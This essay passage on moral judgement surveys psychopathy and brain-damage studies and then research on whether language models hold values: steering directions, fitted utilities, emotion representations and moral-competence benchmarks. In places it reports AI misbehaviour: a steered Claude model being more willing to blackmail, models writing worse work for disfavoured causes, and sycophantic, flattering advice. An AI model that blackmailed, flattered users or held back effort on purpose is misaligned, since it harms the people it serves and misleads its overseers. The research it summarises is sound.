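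### Offenders who know the rules

Psychopaths, who show little guilt or empathy, are the obvious candidates for real amoralists. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths in custody with ten other offenders, using a test developed for children. The test describes a child who breaks a rule and asks whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would then be fine but that hitting would still be wrong. The psychopaths didn't make this distinction, and Blair concluded that without empathy they couldn't see what is special about causing harm.

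Levy (2013), in *Psychopaths and blame*, points out that the psychopaths' mistakes went in an unexpected direction. If they had seen every rule as a mere convention, they should have said that breaking any rule was fine with permission. Instead they tended to say that it would still be wrong. Blair thought that they wanted to seem reformed and get out early. That is plausible, but it makes their answers poor evidence of what they believed.

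*Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (Aharoni et al., 2012) tested whether 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy could identify which acts on a list would be wrong even without a rule against them. The researchers told the offenders that half the acts fit this description, so that no one could look virtuous by condemning the whole list. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the offenders sorted the acts, and the paper concludes that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

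Levy replies that the new instructions changed the question. Blair had asked offenders what they thought was wrong, while the later study in effect asked them what normal people think is wrong. An anthropologist can answer such a question about a society whose rules she rejects. Levy also reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers, as one would expect if people were working out how others use the word "wrong". However, offenders who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. Levy predicts that psychopaths with nothing to gain would deny that some moral rules bind them at all.

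If Levy is right, psychopaths use "wrong" in inverted commas, as Hare thought people could use "rude", to report what others condemn without condemning it themselves. They don't care about morality, but they don't make moral judgments either, so they are no threat to internalism. On this reading, the 2012 study shows that offenders can represent other people's values, whereas an externalist needs offenders who make moral judgments of their own and aren't moved by them.

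Other studies asked people for their own opinions. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual answers in dilemmas about killing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, for example about whether a man should steal medicine for his dying wife. Squaring these correlations shows that psychopathy accounts for less than 3% of the variation in answers to the dilemmas and about 1% of the variation in reasoning. Even the small correlation for the dilemmas needn't reflect bad judgement, since the unusual answer was to sacrifice the one person, and many moral philosophers would do the same.

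Externalists' favourite result comes from Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Among 102 students, psychopathic traits predicted what people said they would do in a dilemma but not what they judged acceptable, which is roughly how an amoralist should answer. But the review *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that asked some American online workers for their own view of an act and others for society's view. The study's results suggest that psychopathic traits affect people's grasp of society's standards as well as their own standards. And students with a few psychopathic traits presumably still care somewhat about right and wrong, so their answers can't show that someone who doesn't care at all can make moral judgments.

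### Judgement after brain damage

The philosopher Adina Roskies thinks that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, make better amoralists. The most famous is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an explosion that drove an iron rod through his head in 1848. Such patients usually keep their intelligence and answer moral questions much as other people do, but they often behave badly and show little emotion about it. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Roskies argues that they refute the internalist claim that everyone who judges an act right has some motivation to do it, and that weakening the claim enough to allow for them makes it uninteresting.

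Michael Cholbi replied that the patients may be able to reason about morality without having any moral beliefs. They might accept only that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* (Roskies, 2006) answers that someone who accepted only such conditionals couldn't say whether selling people is wrong, and the patients can. Cholbi also argued that people who believe something characteristically act on it, and these patients don't. Roskies objects that if "characteristically" means "always", he has assumed the internalism he set out to defend, and if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions.

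Roskies seems to win this exchange, but it is less certain that the patients have no moral motivation. They also make terrible decisions about their own money and friendships, so perhaps they have trouble acting on judgements of any kind. An internalist can then say that moral judgements motivate people *insofar as they are rational*. This is weaker than the claim Roskies attacked, but it still implies that something has gone wrong in anyone who makes a moral judgement and feels no motivation to act on it.

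Internalists can also point out that the patients used to care. Roskies's own theory allows this reply. She thinks that people need the damaged region to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. Similarly, patients with damage to the hippocampus can't form new memories of events but still know who they are. Her evidence includes people who were injured in early childhood and never learned moral concepts properly. So an internalist can give up the claim that every moral judgement motivates, and say instead that nobody can make moral judgements without having cared at some time. On that view, a machine that has never cared couldn't make them.

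The evidence for that version is thin. The best-known study of early injuries described just two people, and it concerned how human children learn morality. Children learn it largely from other people's tears and anger, long before they can follow an argument, whereas a language model learns from written moral argument. Levy allows that people without normal empathy might still learn moral norms in other ways, such as through a system of rules or ideas about virtue. If they can, the early injuries don't show that a machine couldn't.

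## Whether language models hold the values they express

A language model that learned morality from written argument may hold values of its own, or it may only have detailed knowledge of other people's. Its answers don't settle the question, because they would be much the same in either case. But researchers can look inside the model while it answers and check whether its behavior matches the values it expresses.

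### A value as a direction

For every word a language model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, the list has 3,584 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. If replies that express benevolence tend to lie in a different part of this space from other replies, we can find a direction for benevolence by subtracting the average activations of the other replies from those of the benevolent ones.

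Suppose a layer produced only two numbers. If they averaged (5, 2) in benevolent replies and (1, 3) in the rest, the direction v would be (4, −1). Researchers can then add some of this direction to the activations a while the model is writing, which they call steering:

a* = a + αv

With α = 0.5, a reply at (2, 2) moves to (4, 1.5), and the later layers use the altered numbers. If the model's answers now express more benevolence, the direction helps cause them. Too large an α damages the model's general abilities, so researchers usually stop raising it when scores on an unrelated knowledge test start to fall.

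### With and without instructions

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare the values a model expresses unprompted with those it expresses when told to. The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations that touched on Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, achievement and security. Models answered the questions both without standing instructions and with a profile stating, for example, that they valued stimulation. Another model sorted the replies by whether they expressed the value, and the researchers computed a separate direction for each condition.

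The unprompted and instructed directions pointed partly the same way at every layer. To find out what this overlap did, the researchers subtracted from each direction its projection onto the other, leaving only the part at right angles to it. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B with the two original directions and the two remainders, and measured how much more the model endorsed each value, averaging over the ten values and five languages.

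| Direction added | Change on a questionnaire (6-point scale) | Change in free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Instructed | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Unprompted, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Instructed, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The overlap seems to encode the meaning of the value. Directions found in English replies also shifted answers in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. When the researchers plotted the shared directions for all ten values, the pattern resembled Schwartz's circular arrangement of them, with benevolence next to universalism and across from achievement. The leftover differences did not form this pattern.

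The part found only in unprompted replies mostly widened the model's vocabulary. The model often wrote "work" and "project" when steered towards achievement with the unprompted direction, but repeated "achievement" and "goals" when steered with the instructed one. The part found only in instructed replies was similar across values, and adding it made models follow instructions more readily in tasks unrelated to values. That may explain why it changed questionnaire scores so much but affected free answers little more than the unprompted part did.

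All this is good evidence that models represent values and use those representations, but weaker evidence that they hold them. A soldier and an actor playing one both need to know what courage is, even if only the soldier has any. If holding a value requires something beyond representing it, the natural place to look is the part that appears only without instructions, but the researchers mostly found a richer vocabulary there. Holding a value might instead consist in how reliably a model draws on the shared part when nobody has asked it to.

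### From a definition to a decision

A direction could still track little more than a word and its synonyms. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility in six small open models with ten values, including curiosity, equality and courage. For each value, they trained a probe using only abstract discussions of that value. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's activations. A model that understands curiosity should also recognise it in a story about children who find a diary in an attic and spend hours deciphering it, even if the word "curiosity" never appears. The probes picked out the right values in stories about concrete events, and in the reasoning that models wrote before making a decision.

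Steering along a probe's direction also changed what models decided. Models chose the option that favoured a value more often when the researchers strengthened that value, and less often when they weakened it. The researchers tested only cases in which the model was not already nearly certain, so the results do not show that steering can reverse a firm decision. Steering had no visible effect on how models judged abstract passages about the values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values work as stable anchors, but the models were already nearly certain about those passages, which may have left no room for a visible effect.

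Developers can also train a value into a model. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, did so with fifteen values, from empathy and honesty to deception, in eight versions of three open models. They took existing pairs of replies, picked out those in which only one reply expressed the value, and trained the model to favour that reply. This often strengthened other values too, including contrasting ones. Training in positive values made models safer, but training in any of the fifteen, including honesty, made them more human-sounding, validating and sycophantic.

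A person who came to care more about honesty would be unlikely to start flattering people, as the model did. The honest replies in the training data were probably also warm, so the model learned the warmth along with the honesty. Arora and colleagues define an AI's values as behavioural traits that show in its text, and this seems to describe what they changed accurately.

### Turning choices into utilities

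Another way to find out what a model favours is to make it choose. Researchers offer it two outcomes at a time and then look for a set of utilities, one number for each outcome, that would explain its choices. A common formula for the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j is:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_i − u_j))

Suppose there are three possible outcomes: a town repairs its bridge, a rose garden survives a frost, and a stranger gets a kayak. Researchers ask a model to choose between each pair 100 times, swapping the order half the time. It picks the bridge over the garden 73 times and the garden over the kayak 73 times. A utility gap of 1 corresponds to a 0.73 probability of picking the preferred outcome, so the kayak can have a utility of 0, the garden 1 and the bridge 2. Only the gaps matter, so adding 10 to all three would change nothing. With these utilities, the model would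 be expected to pick the bridge over the kayak about 88 times in 100. If it does, the prediction holds for a pair that researchers didn't use to fit the utilities.

Now suppose the model picks the kayak over the bridge 73 times instead. Its choices then form a cycle, which no utilities can reproduce. The best fit gives all three outcomes the same utility and wrongly predicts an even split for every pair. A model that always picks whichever option comes first also ends up with equal utilities, so researchers have to check for that too.

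In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, according to *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). More capable models chose more coherently and showed stronger preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) adds that rankings of this kind often include preferences that no developer intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others.

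Wang and colleagues then ran an experiment in which twenty models had to do the tasks they chose. For example, a model might choose whether to alphabetize ten words or twenty, or which of two questions from the website Quora to answer. Circular choices were again rarer in more capable models, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and circularity on the Quora questions. The correlation weakened to −0.60 without the models that leaned heavily towards one position on the page.

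The models also shared some preferences. They avoided long tasks more when the work was tedious than when it was creative. All twenty avoided questions that asked for an ethical judgement, and they strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted scores imply that a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one with an unwelcome answer about six times in seven. The retired engineer who asks whether her career was worth it may be asking a question that a model would avoid if it could.

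Developers have no obvious reason to train an assistant to dislike tedium, and Wang and colleagues think many of these preferences emerged without anyone planning them. But they couldn't compare the models with versions from before post-training, so they don't know when the preferences appeared.

Utilities fitted to a model's choices can summarise those choices without causing them. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that any agent whose choices are consistent enough behaves *as if* it were maximising some quantity, whether or not anything inside it tracks that quantity. The best evidence he cites that something inside a model does cause its choices comes from Gilg and colleagues (2026), who found a direction in a model's activations that tracked how much it preferred a task. Adding this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise turn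 down. But removing it left the model's ordinary choices almost unchanged, and steering had no effect in a larger model.

### A preferred outcome as a prize

Suppose a gardener says she would do anything for her roses. Her neighbours could test this by offering to protect the roses if she won an essay competition, and seeing whether she tried harder. Zhou and Ackerman gave seven models a similar test. They first fitted utilities, which are scores that predict which option a model will choose, for saving the lives of people of various religions and nationalities, for saving animals of various species, and for political policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back from the fitting, and never less than 88.9%.

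The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions said that if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries, one written for each kind of outcome, without being told what was at stake. The researchers also varied the instructions in other ways.

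| Comparison | How often judges preferred the version named first |
|---|---|
| A prize the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| A strong appeal to do well, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", against "a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause as the prize, against no stated prize | 40.5% |

The result for preferred prizes was indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote no better even when the prize was saving 1,000 lives than when there was no prize. Letting them reason before writing the essays didn't help, and larger gaps in utility had no larger effect.

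The models weren't simply doing their best whatever the prize, since a plain appeal for effort improved their work. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but the prize did make a difference for harmful causes, which suggests another explanation. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained models to oppose, and the models wrote worse for them even after the researchers excluded outright refusals. So what a model's work will lead to can affect how well it works, but perhaps only where training has built that connection. A ranking of lives by nationality may be a real pattern in a model's choices and still have no influence on anything else.

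Zhou and Ackerman mention similarly mixed results from Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Neither result rules out that the strongest current models behave differently. Zhou and Ackerman did not test those models because of the cost.

### How the question is put

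Like people, language models show a gap between the values they state and the choices they make. The size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare sixteen values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then to choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas where those values conflicted. The researchers ranked the values by each method and scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order.

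When models had to pick a side every time, the agreement between their answers to abstract questions and their choices in dilemmas varied widely from model to model. Agreement rose sharply when they could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for the largest Llama 3.1 model. When they could give those answers in the dilemmas as well, agreement fell to around zero or below for many models, because they declined to choose so often that few choices were left to rank.

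The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings, but "depends" may be the most sensible answer when asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. A thoughtful person would probably say the same, and nobody would conclude that she valued neither. Forcing a choice can therefore create a preference that the model didn't have, though researchers can miss real preferences if they accept every "depends". The high agreement in the mixed condition suggests that models hold some priorities firmly and many others loosely.

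Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking of values into its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. If the stated values guided the model's choices, this reminder should not have moved those choices further from the ranking. The choices of a few small models came closer to their stated rankings, but those of many others moved further away, including those of every Claude model tested.

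*Do LLMs Have Values?* found a similar mix of firmness and drift. Advanced models' survey answers had an idealised core, and each model's answers varied around a stable centre. Models also tended to return to their usual stances when instructed to change them. Most models' answers differed more from those of the closest country than any two countries' answers differed from each other. But on a separate subjective task, predicting the emoji in a tweet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half the items when asked five times.

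About half of the 21 models that the researchers examined most closely also varied less than the least varied country. The comparison is a little unfair because one person answering the same questions thousands of times would presumably vary less than a whole country too. The stable centre is more informative, but like the idealised core, it could come from representing values without holding them.

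### Following a value when appearances change

Suppose a patient keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and by coincidence they all practice family medicine. An assistant that understood her reason would recommend a surgeon who explains things well, while one that had noticed only the doctors' specialty would keep recommending family doctors.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models infer a user's values or just the trivial features that accompany them. The researchers showed nine models up to forty choices by an imaginary user who always favoured one value over another, for example avoiding harm over correcting past errors. The option that avoided harm also always had some trivial feature, such as a formal style. The researchers then swapped the trivial features and asked which option the user would choose. The models chose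 the option that matched the user's value 30% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. Telling them to look for the deeper value raised this to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The models did well when the researchers told them which value lay behind the choices, so this result doesn't show that they couldn't recognise the values. People also did well, predicting the user's choice 91% of the time. The models struggled to work out the value from the choices alone, which is a harsh test. A user who has picked the formal option forty times may well like formality, and nothing in the examples shows that the moral explanation is the right one. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better, though larger models did slightly worse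 than smaller ones in this test.

The result concerns the values a model attributes to a user, not values of its own, so it matters most for the hope that a model could end a chain of reasons with something the user cares about. If a model mistakes the retired engineer's love of bridges for a love of steel, it will give her a poor account of her career, whether or not it values anything itself.

### States that resemble feelings

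On some accounts, holding a value requires feelings about it, or at least states that play the same role as feelings. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model read stories about characters in 171 emotional states and computed a direction in its activations for each emotion. The main difference among these directions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. As a user described taking larger and larger doses of a painkiller, the model's activations moved along this scale. Steering the model towards desperation made it more likely to blackmail someone who stood in the way of its goals.

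Iwan Williams accepts that such states exist and affect behaviour, but he doubts that they function as pleasure and pain. Pleasure makes a creature seek more of what causes it, and pain makes it seek less. Steering Claude towards happiness reduced blackmail, and so did steering it towards sadness, so pleasantness as such wasn't driving the behaviour. The model also used the same directions for its own supposed emotions, the user's and those of fictional characters. Being afraid is very different from believing that someone else is afraid, and these directions look more like beliefs about who is feeling what.

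Ren and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing for "less of this" by giving models a way to end a conversation. Models were more likely to end the kinds of conversations that they said, when asked, made them less happy, though this link was much stronger in some models than in others. A model might also leave a conversation and report disliking it because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate, without having any state like displeasure. Nobody has tested whether models act to change their inner states, as people do when they take a painkiller for a headache. Iwan Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out functional pleasure or pain in language models.

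Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, is more willing to say that models have a limited kind of functional emotion, because altering these states changes what the models do. But Zare doubts that they have character, meaning a stable set of emotional dispositions. To have character, a system would need a body, or something like one, whose regulation gives it a stake in what happens. It would also need a history in which emotional episodes add up, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. The gardener's grief for her roses depends on thirty years of growing them. A model that begins each conversation afresh might describe that grief perfectly, but it has no such history of its own.

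### Whose values they would be

Even if a model's states meet every requirement for valuing, the values may belong to the character the model displays rather than to the network. The actor in the comparison with the soldier is likewise distinct from his role and can stop playing it. Marks and colleagues, who compared the network to an author, were willing to attribute values to the Assistant character but wary of attributing them to the network.

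If the values belong to the character, they should change when the network takes on a different character, which researchers can test. Iwan Williams reports that Gilg and colleagues found this for preferences between tasks. A devoted gardener still cares about roses while playing a property developer in a play, but the preferences that researchers measure in a model seem to change with the character.

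Philosophers draw different conclusions from this. Beckmann and Butlin, whose view Iwan Williams discusses, hold that any mental states here would belong to the persona, which the network brings about and doesn't merely pretend to be. On that view, the Assistant could hold values for as long as the persona lasts, and a change of character would be more like a change of person. Williams leans towards the view that the model is playing a role. He points out that models seem to carry an explicit representation of the character that controls how they behave, much as an actor keeps a part in mind, whereas human personality doesn't usually work that way. He offers this as one consideration, not proof, and it does seem inconclusive, since it isn't clear why a mind couldn't be organised this way.

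Developers shape a model's character deliberately. In "Claude's new constitution" (January 2026), Anthropic set out how it wants Claude to behave, mostly by explaining its reasons rather than listing principles, and it uses the document in training. Anthropic wants Claude to generally put safety first when aims conflict, which includes not undermining human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. The constitution describes what Anthropic hopes to produce, but it can't show that training has produced it. Training on the constitution also makes Claude's explanations harder to use as evidence that it holds these values, since a model that has learned the reasons for its values can repeat them whether or not it endorses them.

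### How current models score

The examples of the gardener, the thermostat and the chess engine helped to distinguish several accounts of valuing, and whether the Assistant character of a current model holds values depends on which account is used.

| What valuing might require | Relevant evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stable dispositions to choose | Consistent rankings, especially in capable models, which shift with the way of asking | Mostly satisfied |
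| Endorsement of one's own desires | Models state priorities, but reminders of them often fail to guide choices | Undecided |
| Emotional vulnerability | Representations of emotion affect behaviour, but models use the same ones for other people | Undecided |
| Sentience | Experiments on what a state does leave open whether it feels like anything | Undecided |
| A life of its own | A model does nothing to keep itself in being | Failed |
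| Interpretability | Utilities predict choices very well, but not the quality of work | Partly satisfied |

If having values requires only stable choices, it is no longer plausible that models value nothing. Their choices are less stable than a chess engine's but cover far more of life. An interpretationist has reason to be more cautious, because someone who knew a model's utilities could predict which of two outcomes it would pick, but would wrongly expect it to work harder for that outcome. If a person worked no harder for the outcome they picked, that would suggest their preference was hardly more than an opinion. Models' aversion to harm is a better candidate for a value, because it shows both in what they refuse and in how well they write.

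Endorsement is the least tested of the six. Frankfurt's unwilling addict doesn't merely say he opposes his craving; he struggles against it, even though he always loses. The experiment with reminders comes closest to testing for this in a model, and the results were poor. But the models may never have endorsed its abstract rankings of sixteen values. A better test would let a model criticise one of its own habits, such as avoiding unwelcome truths, and then check whether it tried to resist that habit in later choices.

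The system clearly lacks a life of its own in Heylighen's sense, but this counts against its having values only if valuing requires having something to lose, which is doubtful. Defending step 3, the claim that the system values nothing, therefore requires either that account of valuing or one that requires feeling. If valuing requires feeling, the claim is neither proven nor refuted. The claim is easier to defend if "the system" means the network rather than the Assistant, because a network whose preferences change with the character it plays may have no settled preferences of its own.

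## How well language models answer moral and artistic questions

A model might value nothing and still give good answers, so its answers are worth checking in their own right. Engineers can test a model's claim about how much weight a bridge can carry, but nobody can test in the same way whether a retired engineer's career was worth it. Researchers therefore first have to decide what counts as a good answer to such a question.

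### Marking without an answer key

Most researchers have measured how often language models' moral verdicts agree with people's. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In 52, researchers compared the model's verdicts with a reference answer, usually from crowd workers or experts. Only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable limits even if it didn't match the reference.

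Agreement with the public is a better measure of a model's moral judgment in easy cases, such as whether to mock a dying man, than in contested ones. Suppose a nurse asks whether to tell the man that his son is in prison, and sixty people out of a hundred think she should. A model that advises against it agrees with the other forty, and it would be odd to mark all of them wrong. Public surveys may also include answers written with the help of language models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which they were involved in up to 45% of submissions, so a model may get marks for agreeing with another model.

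Researchers can also grade the reasons a model gives, as a philosophy teacher may give high marks to an essay whose conclusion she rejects. About half of the surveyed papers asked models to justify their verdicts. But the philosopher Seth Lazar, a co-author of the survey, warns in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that the length and style of an answer often sway human raters.

Checking whether a model's answers are stable doesn't require a grader with good moral judgement. If a model gives 4 for 3 + 1 and 5 for 1 + 3, even someone who can't add can see that something is wrong. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, apply the same idea to moral advice, which shouldn't depend on the order in which a user mentions two facts. Stability can't prove that advice is good, because a model that always told people to follow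 their hearts would also be perfectly stable.

### Performance and competence

Julia Haas of Google DeepMind and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (*Nature*, February 2026). A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers, and it is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who separated a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it. A tired speaker knows more grammar than their sentences show, whereas the worry with models is that their answers may be better than their grasp of the subject.

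Language models have learned from text that includes most published moral dilemmas and a great deal of commentary on them. A sensible answer about a runaway trolley may have come from that text, so it is weak evidence of moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. One remedy is to write cases that no model can have read about, including some that look like a familiar wrong but aren't one. The philosopher Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, mentions a puzzle about artificial insemination with very odd family relationships (UAB Reporter, 2026).

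The paper raises two further difficulties. The first is that many things can bear on a moral question, and models have to tell them apart from things that don't. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The second is that moral views vary between cultures, and a model can argue from several incompatible ones without having a settled view of its own. May doubts that any current system is morally competent but thinks a future one might be.

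The *Nature* definition of competence concerns only what a model's answers depend on, so a model can meet it without caring about anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that some people would reserve the term for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current models would not meet that standard. The *Nature* definition is easier to test, because researchers can change one detail of a case and see whether the answer changes when it should.

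### What changes a model's advice

Tennant and colleagues ran 48,000 simulated conversations in which a user asked four leading models what to do in 200 short dilemmas, each with one reason for an action and one against it. One of the four, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also rated all the final advice, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

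| What the researchers changed | Effect on the final advice |
|---|---|
| The user also talked about the weather | None |
| The user added a relevant new fact | Average shifts of up to 0.66 towards the side the fact supported |
| The user said at the start what they wanted to do | Average shifts of 0.04 to 0.13 towards the user's view in three models, and no significant shift in Claude |
| The two reasons came in the opposite order | The advice reversed in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model |
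| The two reasons came in separate messages instead of one | The advice reversed in 10–24% of cases, depending on the model |

The models clearly distinguished relevant facts from small talk. For example, in a dilemma about whether to expose a resort's unethical practices, it is relevant that the guest has no internet connection and leaves in two hours. But the models also gave more weight to the later of two reasons, though only when the reasons came in separate messages.

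The reversals may be less serious than they sound. The researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, so a very small shift could reverse the answer of a model that only slightly favored one side. A user who brings up a reason after the model's first reply may also think that reason is important. People are prone to order effects too, and the experiment had no human comparison group. Still, a nurse who got opposite advice because she mentioned the son's wishes before the father's would have good reason to feel let down.

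The user's opinion had a small average effect on the models' advice, but in single cases it moved the advice by as much as 1.5 points on the two-point scale. After users stated a view, models also more often used language that justified it, for example by helping the user go ahead with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. It is harder to notice than a changed verdict because each answer looks well reasoned on its own. Claude resisted it best, but in dilemmas about risky AI behaviour it also hardly responded to good new reasons for acting, so some of its resistance may be a general tendency not to change its advice.

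In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) found evidence that models may be imitating moral judgement. They gave models dilemmas that either stated a person's demographic group or left it to be inferred from clues. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when models had to infer the group, even when they inferred it correctly. Since a correct inference gave the models the same information as the label, the label itself seems to have prompted some of their fairness.

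### Noticing what matters

Weighing the considerations in a case requires noticing them first. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) first compared models' analyses with people's on only twelve cases. Judges who didn't know who had written each analysis rated the models' at least as highly as people's. The researchers then mixed the relevant facts in with irrelevant ones, and several models did worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, became much worse at picking out what mattered, according to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary from Lazar's research group.

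Newer models seem to have overcome this weakness. For the larger test in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, the researchers generated 1,000 cases and asked eight models from 2026 to list the morally relevant features of each. They asked again after adding an emotional anecdote, a lot of irrelevant detail or an unrelated chat, and compared the two lists. To do this they turned each feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how closely two such lists a and b point in the same direction:

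cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A score of 1 means that two features point in the same direction. The researchers found each feature's best match in the other list and averaged the scores. If a model's first list contained a broken promise and a frightened child, and their best matches in its second list scored 0.9 and 0.8, the case would score 0.85.

The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were still finding much the same features. A very small model from 2024 often scored no higher than that lower range, so the measure can detect failure. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could also look stable by giving the same bland list every time. The comparison with unrelated cases would expose the most blatant version of this, because those lists would match too.

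Added noise changed how many features most models listed. A model may also identify the same features but weigh them differently. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites an experiment in which irrelevant emotional stories shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

### Marked against philosophers

MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, tests how language models reason about moral dilemmas. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an answer identifies everyone affected. Models analysed the dilemmas, and an automated judge checked their analyses against the criteria. The best models met roughly 60 to 75% of the criteria, weighted by importance. According to MINT Lab, models averaged 77.5% on criteria about avoiding harm but 41.5% on those about logical reasoning.

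Zhu and Lazar object that nobody knows whether 70% is a bad score, because no philosopher's analysis was marked. They instead had models write the marking criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the criteria from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0% of the philosophers' points, and models also added many points the philosophers had left out.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations bear on a dilemma. It is weaker evidence that they reason well, because giving advice requires deciding what matters most, and a model can list every consideration without doing that. Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model, covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points in its lists but scored only 54.4% for its analyses. Zhu and Lazar accept that these are different abilities.

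The benchmark's rules required each criterion to fit most good answers, but when Zhu and Lazar had a model check all 11,450 published criteria, it flagged 44% as too specific. After two models revised those, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of the original criteria were unfair, for example because they demanded two things at once. But with the more general wording, a small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0, higher than several leading models. Either small models reason about morals nearly as well as large ones, or the revised test is too easy to tell them apart.

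### Judgements that fit together

A model could give a reasonable answer to every question and still contradict itself from one to the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with "ladders" of seven statements, each describing something a little better than the last. For example, a ladder might start with a village getting a shelf of library books and end with a fine library that is open every evening. Models chose between each rung and 30 unrelated outcomes, such as a stranger getting a kayak, 20 times per pair. If pᵢ is how often a model prefers rung i to the kayak, a coherent model should satisfy:

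p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇

On average, 59.5% of these series never went down. The figure was 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on and 10.1% for a base model with no post-training. Yet when models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. They picked the fine library over the shelf of books, but sometimes picked the shelf over the kayak and the kayak over the library.

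The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in a series counts as failure, and most series rose overall. Even so, the result is less favourable than earlier findings that more capable models make more coherent choices. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 74.3% of the time.

Pass rates also varied by subject. Models with reasoning switched on passed 89% of the time on questions about life and species but only 39% on questions about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that people disagree widely about freedom and religion, and that models reproduce the contradictions in what people write. Lazar suspects, but hasn't yet tested, that post-training gives a model a coherent character only on subjects close to those it covered, and that on other subjects the base model's mix of characters returns.

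### Seeing a reason and acting on it

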